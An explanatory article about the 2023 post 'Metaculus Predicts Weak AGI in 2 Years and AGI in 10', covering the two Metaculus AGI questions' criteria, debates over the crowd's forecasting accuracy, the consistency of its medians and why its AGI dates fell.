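# "Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10": the 2023 post, the debate about it, and what the forecasts did next

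## The post and the two questions it reported

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. One question concerns a "weakly general" system, the other a "general" system that must pass harder tests. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Chris Leong posted a note about both questions on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk, and the EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement.

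*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) is under a hundred words long. It reported that Metaculus forecasts now put weak AGI "a little over two years" away and AGI about ten years away, or around the middle of 2025 and around 2033. Leong called this concerning and wondered whether it might be the "fire alarm" for AGI.

The post warned that Metaculus might be wrong, so readers should look at other sources as well. It also noted that the dates were for when the public learns of such a system, which could be some time after a laboratory has built it.

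### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus resembles a prediction market without the trading. According to its *FAQ*, users enter their probabilities directly and the site combines them. On a "when" question, each forecaster uses sliders to spread probability over possible dates. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (N), and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, so newer forecasts count for more.

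Because of this weighting, roughly √N people have to make or revise a forecast before the community prediction moves much. The weak question had about 1,700 forecasters by late 2025, but the newest 41 or so carried about 40% of the total weight, so a few dozen people could shift the prediction.

The headline number is the median, the date by which the crowd gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Metaculus also shows the dates for 25% and 75%, which mark the ends of the middle half of the forecast. For example, one stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of 2 May 2027 and a middle half running from 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030. The crowd thus gave a 25% chance to a date after May 2030, including 1.5% to a date after 2200. The middle half reached 16 months back from the median but three years forward.

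Leong gave only the medians. Even a reader who fully trusted the crowd's forecast in March 2023 should have given a 50% chance that weak AGI would take longer than the "little over two years" in the note.

Metaculus had a second aggregate at the time, the Metaculus Prediction, which it retired in November 2024. Metaculus staff said it gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then "extremised" the result, pushing it further from the middle to correct for people's habitual caution. The site hid this aggregate while a question was open, so Leong's figures presumably came from the community prediction.

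### The weak question

Anthony (2020) posted the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus on 18 January 2020, with a closing date of 1 January 2200. The site shows no surname, but this is probably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who founded Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin.

The wording in force in March 2023 survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). To count, a single system has to meet four conditions, all of them supposedly easy for "a typical college-educated human":

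- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, and no program ever won its silver medal. By the account in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a winner has to convince the judges that the human is the machine.
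- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande dataset, on which people also score 90% or more. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can settle. If the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big, the reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. That meant a score of 600 in 2016. The system may use only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are fair game.
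- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is notoriously hard for learning programs because a player must do many things right before scoring any points. At sixty frames a second, 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million that researchers customarily allow a program on an Atari game.

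The Turing test condition requires the most judgement. Metaculus administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because past Loebner judges gave the chatbots Winograd schemas. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions, since it is the only one in which someone is trying to make the machine fail.

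Besides passing the four tests, the system must be "unified". A developer can't combine a language model with a separate game-playing program and enter the pair. A single system has to do everything and be able to discuss it, for example by explaining how it solved an SAT problem or by reporting its progress in the game and what is on the screen. Anthony added that this was meant only to exclude sub-systems "cobbled together", not to add a test of introspection.

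The limit on SAT exams seems not to have lasted as long as the other criteria. It is in the March 2023 copy and in the text that a commenter pasted under Leong's post the day after the post appeared. At least one later quotation of the criteria ends at the page images and omits the limit. This looks like an edit to the question, although the person quoting it may have shortened the text. The limit was awkward for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. A company that trains on text scraped from the web may not know how many SAT exams that text contains, and it has no commercial reason to remove them.

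The question can resolve if someone directly demonstrates a qualifying system or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes much later. That date may therefore already have passed while people are still forecasting.

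### The strong question

Matthew Barnett's strong question opened on 23 August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). An older version of its text survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a site where people bet play money. Here the tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", a higher bar than the typical graduate of the weak question. There are again four:

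- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the computer. One success is enough, provided that Metaculus administrators think the test well designed.
- It has general robotic abilities. Given suitable actuators and instructions written for people, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. Again one demonstration will do.
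- It scores at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The dataset goes by the name MMLU and consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. The measure is "top-1 strict accuracy": the system submits one program per problem, and that program has to pass every test case.

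The same "unified" rule applies, with the model car in place of the video game. The system should be able to say how far the assembly has progressed and what the parts are.

The MMLU condition has since become looser. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, captured on 15 March 2026, requires only the 90% average, with no minimum for each subject. A system that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 50% in the last would still average just over 90%, so it would pass the new condition but fail the old one. Administrators may edit a question at any time, though Metaculus promises to take great care with the resolution terms once forecasting has begun. The strong forecasts of 2023 and 2026 are therefore for slightly different questions.

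As before, this question can resolve through a demonstration of all four abilities or a credible statement by the developers. It can also resolve through a majority vote by the author and two experts, which here does not require a dispute. Whichever happens first decides the question.

### What the forecasters were forecasting

The title of Leong's post uses "AGI" twice, but the conditions above don't closely match what most people mean by the term. Readers on the EA Forum noticed this within a day. In the comments, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. Microsoft researchers had just published a paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Yan thought that already seemed to go beyond "weak" AGI.

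Erich Grunewald replied that the question "is not actually forecasting weak AGI" and pasted in its four conditions. This answers Yan, because the question would stay open until one system met all four, and nobody had shown GPT-4, however impressive it was, exploring the 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

David Mathers pointed out that the Metaculus definitions do not require anything transformative, such as the ability to automate all labour or scientific research. He called them "a bunch of technical benchmarks that aren't that important on their own" and said people presume that the benchmarks go along with the things they care about.

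Leong had heard this objection before. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported in April 2022 that the predicted date for the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036, apparently on the strong question. Ryan Carey warned readers that the criteria amounted to one system doing four tasks "that are already almost solved", which would not be enough to automate all human work. "Almost solved" was a generous description of one task, which required a robot to build a scale model from the instruction booklet. Leong had partly conceded Carey's point in a footnote to the post, saying that the criteria are not quite what people usually mean by AGI because a forecasting competition needs something objective. Leong added that an AI meeting the criteria would surely have immense implications anyway.

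Questions about AGI do need objective resolution criteria. A Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, would instead resolve on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One commenter liked the idea of such a bet but refused this one, on the grounds that industry experts are biased. It is hard to write a question that is both fully checkable and fully about AGI.

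Leong's claim of "immense implications" is harder to defend. Nearly all the tests on the two lists are short. A Winograd schema takes seconds, an SAT section about an hour, and the strong question's Turing test two hours. Only the video game and the model car require sustained effort, and neither resembles a job. A system could pass every test on the weak list, and so resolve the question, but have little wider effect because it still couldn't run a project for a month, recover from its own mistakes, or take over an accountant's work.

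A company could also build a system that does most office work and never enter it for the tests. Even very capable commercial chatbots make poor candidates for a Turing test, since they readily say that they are AIs, and a judge can also expose one by asking for something that its developer forbids and seeing it refuse. To pass, somebody would have to build a version that pretends to be human, which customers don't need. They don't need a system that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* either. And if an AI could do every desk job but could not control a robot's hands, the strong question would stay open until that ability was developed. The developers' statement partly solves this problem, because developers can vouch for an ability without demonstrating it, but they would still have to believe that the system met all the conditions.

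If forecasters did follow the text, Leong's first figure was a bolder prediction than it sounds. A single system has to meet all four conditions, so the chance of that happening by a given date cannot be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. A median in mid-2025 therefore meant at least a 50% chance for each test by then. If the four were independent and equally likely, each would need a chance of about 84%, since 0.84⁴ is roughly one half. In practice they are linked, because a better language model helps with the conversation, the schemas and the SAT at once, though much less with the game.

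Users of the EA Forum have disagreed for years about whether forecasters did follow the text. Some think Metaculus regulars are used to reading the detailed conditions, while others suspect that many simply answer the question in the title. In March 2023, a forecaster working from the conditions would want to know whether any laboratory planned to have a language model play an Atari game, while one working from the title would see the release of GPT-4 as reason enough to bring the date forward.

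## How far the crowd's AI forecasts could be trusted

Less than two hours after Leong posted on the EA Forum, Guy Raveh downvoted the post, saying that Metaculus forecasts on this subject "aren't more reliable than chance" and that people shouldn't defer to them. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant. If it meant spreading the probability of AGI evenly over future years, Mukobi thought Metaculus obviously did better. Mukobi agreed that nobody should defer to the forecasts, but saw them as a rough average of informed opinion and found it useful to know how that opinion had changed.

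Raveh answered that the forecasts were no more informative than flipping a coin to decide whether AGI would come in one period or another. This is hard to turn into a rival forecast, because a coin gives the same odds for any cut-off. AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and also a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, which is possible only if it has no chance of arriving in between. Raveh said there was no obvious "default distribution" to use instead.

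Vasco Grilo wasn't sure how much to trust Metaculus, but he did not think it obvious that people should ignore its AI forecasts. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined several judgement-based forecasts of AI timelines. Among the sources Grilo listed, only Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, got a higher weight. Those weights were judgements, but Grilo had also published a numerical analysis of Metaculus's record that same morning.

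Neither AGI question had resolved, so nobody could score the AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a general gap in the field, because forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly, only on nearer questions that resolve. The argument therefore depended on how well the crowd had done on other questions about AI.

### The record on yes-or-no questions

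The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true exactly 70% of the time, their average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. So on uncertain questions, even someone with perfectly accurate probabilities scores only a little better than 0.25.

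*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found that the community prediction had an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.126 over all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence", which Grilo called close to random. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in that category had resolved as "yes". Someone who knew this in advance and gave 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

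These averages cover the whole life of each question, including the last days, when the answer may be nearly certain. Gideon Futerman asked how the crowd had done further ahead, and Grilo posted the scores by distance from the resolution:

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community prediction, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
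| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

Six months ahead, the community prediction on AI was barely better than saying 50% every time, and a year ahead it was slightly worse. Grilo suggested that Raveh might have had this in mind, and it is the best evidence for Raveh's claim.

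The evidence is also very thin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% on each of 13 unrelated questions should get about four wrong, for a score of 0.21. Getting six wrong would raise the score to 0.275, and six or more will go wrong about one time in six, so even a perfectly calibrated crowd could have scored worse than 0.254. The rows also cover different sets of questions, since only long-lived ones have a forecast from a year before, and this may explain part of the rise from 0.198 to 0.254. The last row covers a single question, on which the community prediction gave about 46% to what happened and the Metaculus Prediction about 92%.

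The Metaculus Prediction did much better than the crowd's plain median throughout. Both drew on the same people's forecasts, so the crowd evidently knew more about AI than its median showed. However, readers of Leong's post could not see the Metaculus Prediction for the two AGI questions.

### Metaculus grades itself

In May 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis, by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They objected that the 0.237 figure came from only some of the site's AI questions. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

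*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) had already reported almost the same figure in April, a Brier score of 0.210 for the community prediction on 64 AI questions. It compared this with a rule that gives each new question a probability roughly equal to the share of earlier questions in the same categories that resolved "yes". The rule scored 0.248, which is worse, so the crowd did add something. But a forecaster could also score 0.210 by giving 54.2% to the actual outcome of every question. Grilo thought that moving from 50% to 54.2% would not usually change a decision, though the gain on a particular question could be larger.

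Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and drew random outcomes from them many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207, so the record was compatible with perfect calibration. Metaculus concluded that nobody could call it "near chance". This does not follow, because a forecaster who says 50% before every coin toss is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25, the score expected from chance. The better reply to Raveh is that 0.207 is modestly lower than 0.25.

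Leong's two figures came from "when" questions, so the second half of the analysis bears on them more closely. It covered 88 resolved questions whose answer was a number or a date, and it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To compute this, one rescales the range of possible answers to run from 0 to 1. At every point x in the range, the forecast implies a probability that the answer will be x or lower, and one can give that probability a Brier score. The CRPS is the average of these scores over the whole range:

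CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to values at or below x, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range scores 0.083 if the outcome is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end. On the 88 questions, an even spread would have averaged 0.172. The community prediction averaged 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time.

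Mukobi had proposed roughly this comparison and was right about the result. But an even spread is easy to beat, especially on a question with a wide range. The weak AGI question allows dates up to 2200, so an even spread starting in 2023 would put half its probability after 2110. If the system arrived in 2030 and years were counted evenly, the even spread would score about 0.30, where lower is better. A forecaster who had been certain of 2060 would score 0.17, comfortably beating the even spread despite being thirty years off.

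One reader asked for the data and the code, noting that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest. The person who wrote the code pointed to the site's public data interface, offered to share the code, and said that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst. Metaculus also conceded that a good record across AI questions does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one. Its AI categories included questions about export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, and success on those may have little to do with predicting when AGI will arrive.

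Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), an outside review of the results, found that about 70% of the final forecasts beat an even spread of probability across the possible answers. The average margin was small, however. On a logarithmic score where an even spread gets zero and higher is better, the Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance", despite prize money for the forecasters. Accuracy did not clearly fall with distance, but the review only compared forecasts of less than a year with forecasts of about two years, while Leong's second figure was for ten years.

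### Too slow or too fast?

Inaccurate forecasts can still be useful if they err in a known direction, because readers can correct for the error. Prieto found no consistent direction across the tournament as a whole, but the forecasts were too low for AI benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a longer comparison on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice test that also appears in the strong question. In 2022, the first year, actual scores were far higher than the commissioned forecasts had considered likely. By mid-2023 the best systems had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt had the best-calibrated forecasts of these results. Forecasters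 on Hypermind, a rival platform, underestimated progress the most.

This is the most favourable evidence for Metaculus, since it concerns the same crowd and one of the tests that the strong question uses. But it consists of only two numbers forecast about a year ahead.

Later reviews scored other groups of forecasters. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The organisers reported the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did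 that July.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the end of the year was 40% and the best result 40.7%.
- Cybench, a test of hacking skills, came out at 82% against a forecast of 62%.
- SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, went the other way, with 80.9% against a forecast of 88%.
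- OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, nearly twice the $16 billion that the median respondent expected.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had expected somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and much too little revenue.

AI then progressed faster in 2026 than nearly everyone had forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI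 had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve, most of all in mathematics. That may be a reason to move the crowd's AGI dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much, because the Metaculus crowd was roughly right about MATH and MMLU in 2023. The AGI questions also depend on whether anyone builds and presents a system that meets every condition.

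A good forecasting record over one year also seems to be weak evidence that someone is right about the next ten. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected this later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on the risk of human extinction.

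### Were the forecasts consistent with each other?

In a LessWrong comment on Leong's post, Christopher King raised an objection that didn't depend on any track record. King said that Metaculus's forecasts were "not internally consistent" and linked to a third forecast. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covered the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, and the community prediction was 42.6 months, or about three and a half years. The dates for weak AGI and AGI in Leong's post were nearly eight years apart. Adding 42.6 months to the weak AGI date of mid-2025 gives superintelligence around the start of 2029, four years before AGI.

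Teerth Aloke put this down to a "difference in criteria". King replied that the criteria still implied a gap at least as long as the difference between the other two forecasts. Metaculus has defined superintelligence as AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans. King presumably reasoned that such a system could pass the strong question's tests, so it should not arrive before the first system that passes them.

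King was right about the order of events, and Aloke's reply doesn't deal with that. The error lies in subtracting one median from another. Imagine a forecaster who considers three futures equally likely, with arrival times in years from now:

| | Weak AGI | AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second future | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Third future | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Median | 2 | 10 | 3 |

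The medians for weak AGI and AGI are 2 and 10 years, as in the title of Leong's post. They differ by eight years, but the median gap is three years. If superintelligence followed AGI within a few months, this forecaster could answer 42.6 months without contradiction. King's expectation holds for averages. The average times are 4 and 8⅓ years, and the average gap is exactly the difference, 4⅓ years. Medians don't subtract this way because the future in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of the others.

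The third future could come about if no developer bothered with the Atari game until a system could already do everything else.

This explanation is possible, but it may not be the actual one. The crowd was at least very unsure about the gap. A November 2024 copy of casens's question shows a median of 42.2 months, almost the same as in March 2023, with the middle half running from 12 to nearly 142 months. An eight-year (96-month) gap was well inside that range.

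The questions also drew different groups of forecasters. By October 2025, 332 people had forecast the gap to superintelligence, and about 1,700 had forecast the date of weak AGI. The published medians could therefore conflict even if each person's views were consistent. The forecasters aren't necessarily to blame for this, but King still has a practical point, because readers can't safely add the site's medians together to get a timeline.

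By July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was 28.1 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, while its median dates for weak and strong AGI were about 38 months apart. Adding the 28.1 months to the weak AGI date still put superintelligence before strong AGI, though the gap had shrunk from four years to ten months.

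## Why the forecasts fell, and whether forecasters updated badly

Metaculus forecasts had moved a long way in both directions before the two dates in Leong's post. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, forecasters in early 2020 expected weak AGI around 2051. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 that May, and by August the median was 2032. It rose to 2047 by October 2021, then began to fall again.

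### When the dates moved

The medians below come mostly from forum posts and comments, some written well after the dates they report on. Several of the weak AGI dates come from *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a post that Bill Benzon kept updating on his blog. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives both medians for 31 October 2022.

| Date of reading | Weak AGI | AGI |
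|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | mid-2025 | 2033 |

The 2036 figure that Leong reported in April 2022 fits only the weak question, although Leong called it the date of "the first AGI", which sounds like the strong one. Alexander (2022), in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, wrote that the weak median had dropped from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week, and 2036 falls within that range. The strong median was still 2045 two days later, according to a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. Ryan Carey's remark that the four tasks were "almost solved" also fits the weak question better, since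 its list has no model car task.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The weak median had already fallen about 19 years from its peak before ChatGPT came out, and fell only about three more by Leong's 2023 post. The strong median fell five years between April and October 2022 and another seven by March 2023. The two releases therefore came too late to explain most of the fall in the weak median, though they may explain much of the fall in the strong one. They did make a large difference to the expected wait for weak AGI, which fell after October from over five years to a little over two.

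### Extrapolating the fall

In a comment on Leong's 2023 LessWrong post, Gabe M (presumably the Gabriel Mukobi of the EA Forum discussion) plotted the history of the strong question and drew a straight line through it, which fell by 5.5 forecast years per calendar year. Gabe M calculated that the forecast date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. On that day the crowd would think it as likely as not that somebody had already announced AGI.

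With dates written as decimals, the line is:

forecast = 2025.77 + 5.5 × (2025.77 − today)

For 24 March 2023 (2023.23), this gives 2039.7. The actual median that day was about 2033, so the line was nearly seven years too late at the point where its projection was supposed to begin.

The commenter gwern pointed out that the plot was shaped like an upside-down V, with forecasts drifting later through 2021 and then dropping "like a stone". A single line therefore fits neither half. Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 onwards. On the new line, the forecast date moved 16 years earlier per year and would meet the current date on Halloween 2023. It does give about 2033 for March 2023, but it gives about 2044 for July 2022, when the median was at one point June 2036.

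Another commenter, dsj, objected that the choice of model can "preordain the conclusion". He or she saw the same points as one steep revision in early 2022, followed by a noisy stretch that was flat or falling slowly. On that reading, extrapolating would add nothing to the existing forecast of 2033, because a flat forecast stays at the same date. Both of Gabe M's dates have since passed with the question still open, and in July 2026 the Metaculus median was November 2030.

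Extrapolating opinions has a further problem. A forecaster who was convinced that the crowd would soon predict 2023, and would be right to, had no reason to wait for the crowd before predicting 2023 too.

### New evidence or new forecasters

gwern was puzzled by the timing, because the turn seemed to come in December 2021, before any obvious breakthrough. dsj thought the data too noisy to pick out a month, but suggested that forecasters might have noticed chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering.

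The sharp drop on the weak question in April 2022 is easier to match with events. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* pointed to three: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose paper suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently. Alexander still found the reaction strangely large, because forecasters had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to 10 and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade.

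Alexander also offered an explanation less flattering to the forecasters. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for most of his career, had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The announcement frightened readers but contained little new information about timelines. Alexander worried about an "information cascade", in which people adopt a view because others hold it, and others then treat their agreement as further evidence for it.

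A week later, an anonymous LessWrong user raised a second alarm, giving a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported this estimate. Leong's April post linked to the same four papers that prompted this alarm.

Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's April post, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had joined with earlier dates. He thought both would be equally informative in a market where people bet money, but on a forecasting site the second might only reflect a change in who was forecasting. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. AllAmericanBreakfast said about 60 of the new forecasters had joined in the previous few days, and could not tell whether they had thought carefully about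 the papers or were following the crowd.

Seventy newcomers can have a large effect on the median under Metaculus's weighting. If they had all forecast last and nobody else had revised, they would have been a fifth of the forecasters but carried about seven-eighths of the total weight. Some earlier forecasters revised too, so the newcomers' actual share of the weight was smaller. But the median could still move fast. Benzon checked the weak AGI question at 2 p.m. on 19 April and again before 5 p.m., and the median date was about five months earlier the second time.

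At least one existing forecaster revised his forecast, and for a good reason. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. David Johnston wrote in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) that he had doubted anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, and had expected the question to stay open well after the separate abilities existed. Gato removed most of that doubt. His forecast had been 2034 when the crowd's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026.

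Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was less impressed because Gato combined components that researchers had already published. He thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier. That is a fair complaint about anyone who was surprised that such a system was possible. But Johnston had doubted whether a laboratory would choose to build one, and he couldn't have learned that from the published components.

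Nobody in these discussions had the individual forecasts needed to tell the two explanations apart. Newcomers probably made the April drop steeper, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fall. The median for weak AGI kept falling for another eleven months, by which time a brief panic should have faded. Outside Metaculus, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of experts it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. Forecasts on the strong AGI question look more erratic. Their median moved seven years further into the future between July and September 2022, and no setback in AI research that summer would justify such a change.

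### Should forecasters have moved sooner?

To "update" is to revise a belief in light of new evidence. An anonymous commenter under Leong's 2023 post said they kept hearing that people who update should "update all the way". The argument was that insiders had known for three years what language models could do, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should not have changed anybody's mind about AGI.

The commenter answered that most people were not insiders. Before the public could try these systems, news about AI sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams, and people had to use them to tell GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, which the commenter said did not. For most people, then, the relevant evidence was only a few months old. This is a good defence of ordinary people who changed their minds in early 2023. It is a weaker defence of Metaculus, because the median forecast for weak AGI had already fallen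 most of the way before ChatGPT existed.

Yudkowsky had made the complaint more harshly in April 2022. In a post about the weak AGI question, he described others who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", years after he had updated the same way. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better by forecasting what its own forecast would be in three years. When the forecast date moved earlier again in May, he wrote that people could have reached the same conclusion from the "empty string", meaning with no new input.

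Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky was claiming credit without having made forecasts that anyone could score. A track record needs clear predictions, made in advance with probabilities, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had not published a distribution for the question, but he answered that his April post implied a further drop within three years, and that the drop had come within a month.

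Two commenters objected to this. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. A user called artifex thought most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same prediction, because the medians were so volatile that a five-year drop at some point within three years was nearly certain. artifex gave an 80% chance of such a drop on the general AI question, and later reported that it had happened, as had a five-year move in the other direction.

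Zack M. Davis suggested, more charitably to Yudkowsky, that he may have concluded in 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat a world champion, that deep learning would go far, while the crowd needed the 2022 releases of DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato to reach the same view. Yudkowsky was right that the weak AGI date would keep falling that year, but this does not show that the crowd had reasoned badly.

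### What sound updating looks like

Probability theory does restrict how beliefs may change. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is:

p(today) = Σ P(evidence) × p(after seeing that evidence)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that language models will improve quickly next year. If they do, the forecaster will put the chance of weak AGI by 2030 at 40%, and if they don't, at 8%. Today's forecast should therefore be 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 8% = 32%. The forecast will probably rise by 8 points but may fall by 24, and weighted by their probabilities these changes cancel out. So it isn't necessarily a mistake for forecasts to move in what Yudkowsky calls "predictable directions". It would be a mistake to expect the forecast to rise on average and not raise it now.

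Expected dates behave in a similar way. A commenter on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. At the start one expects 20 rolls, and after a first roll that isn't a 1, one expects 21 in total. Each roll has a 95% chance of moving the expected end one roll later and a 5% chance of moving it 19 rolls earlier. A sound forecast can thus drift later for a long time and then drop suddenly, which is roughly gwern's upside-down V. But the weak median moved 15 years later in the 14 months to October 2021, which is too much to explain by waiting alone, since that should delay a date by about a year per year.

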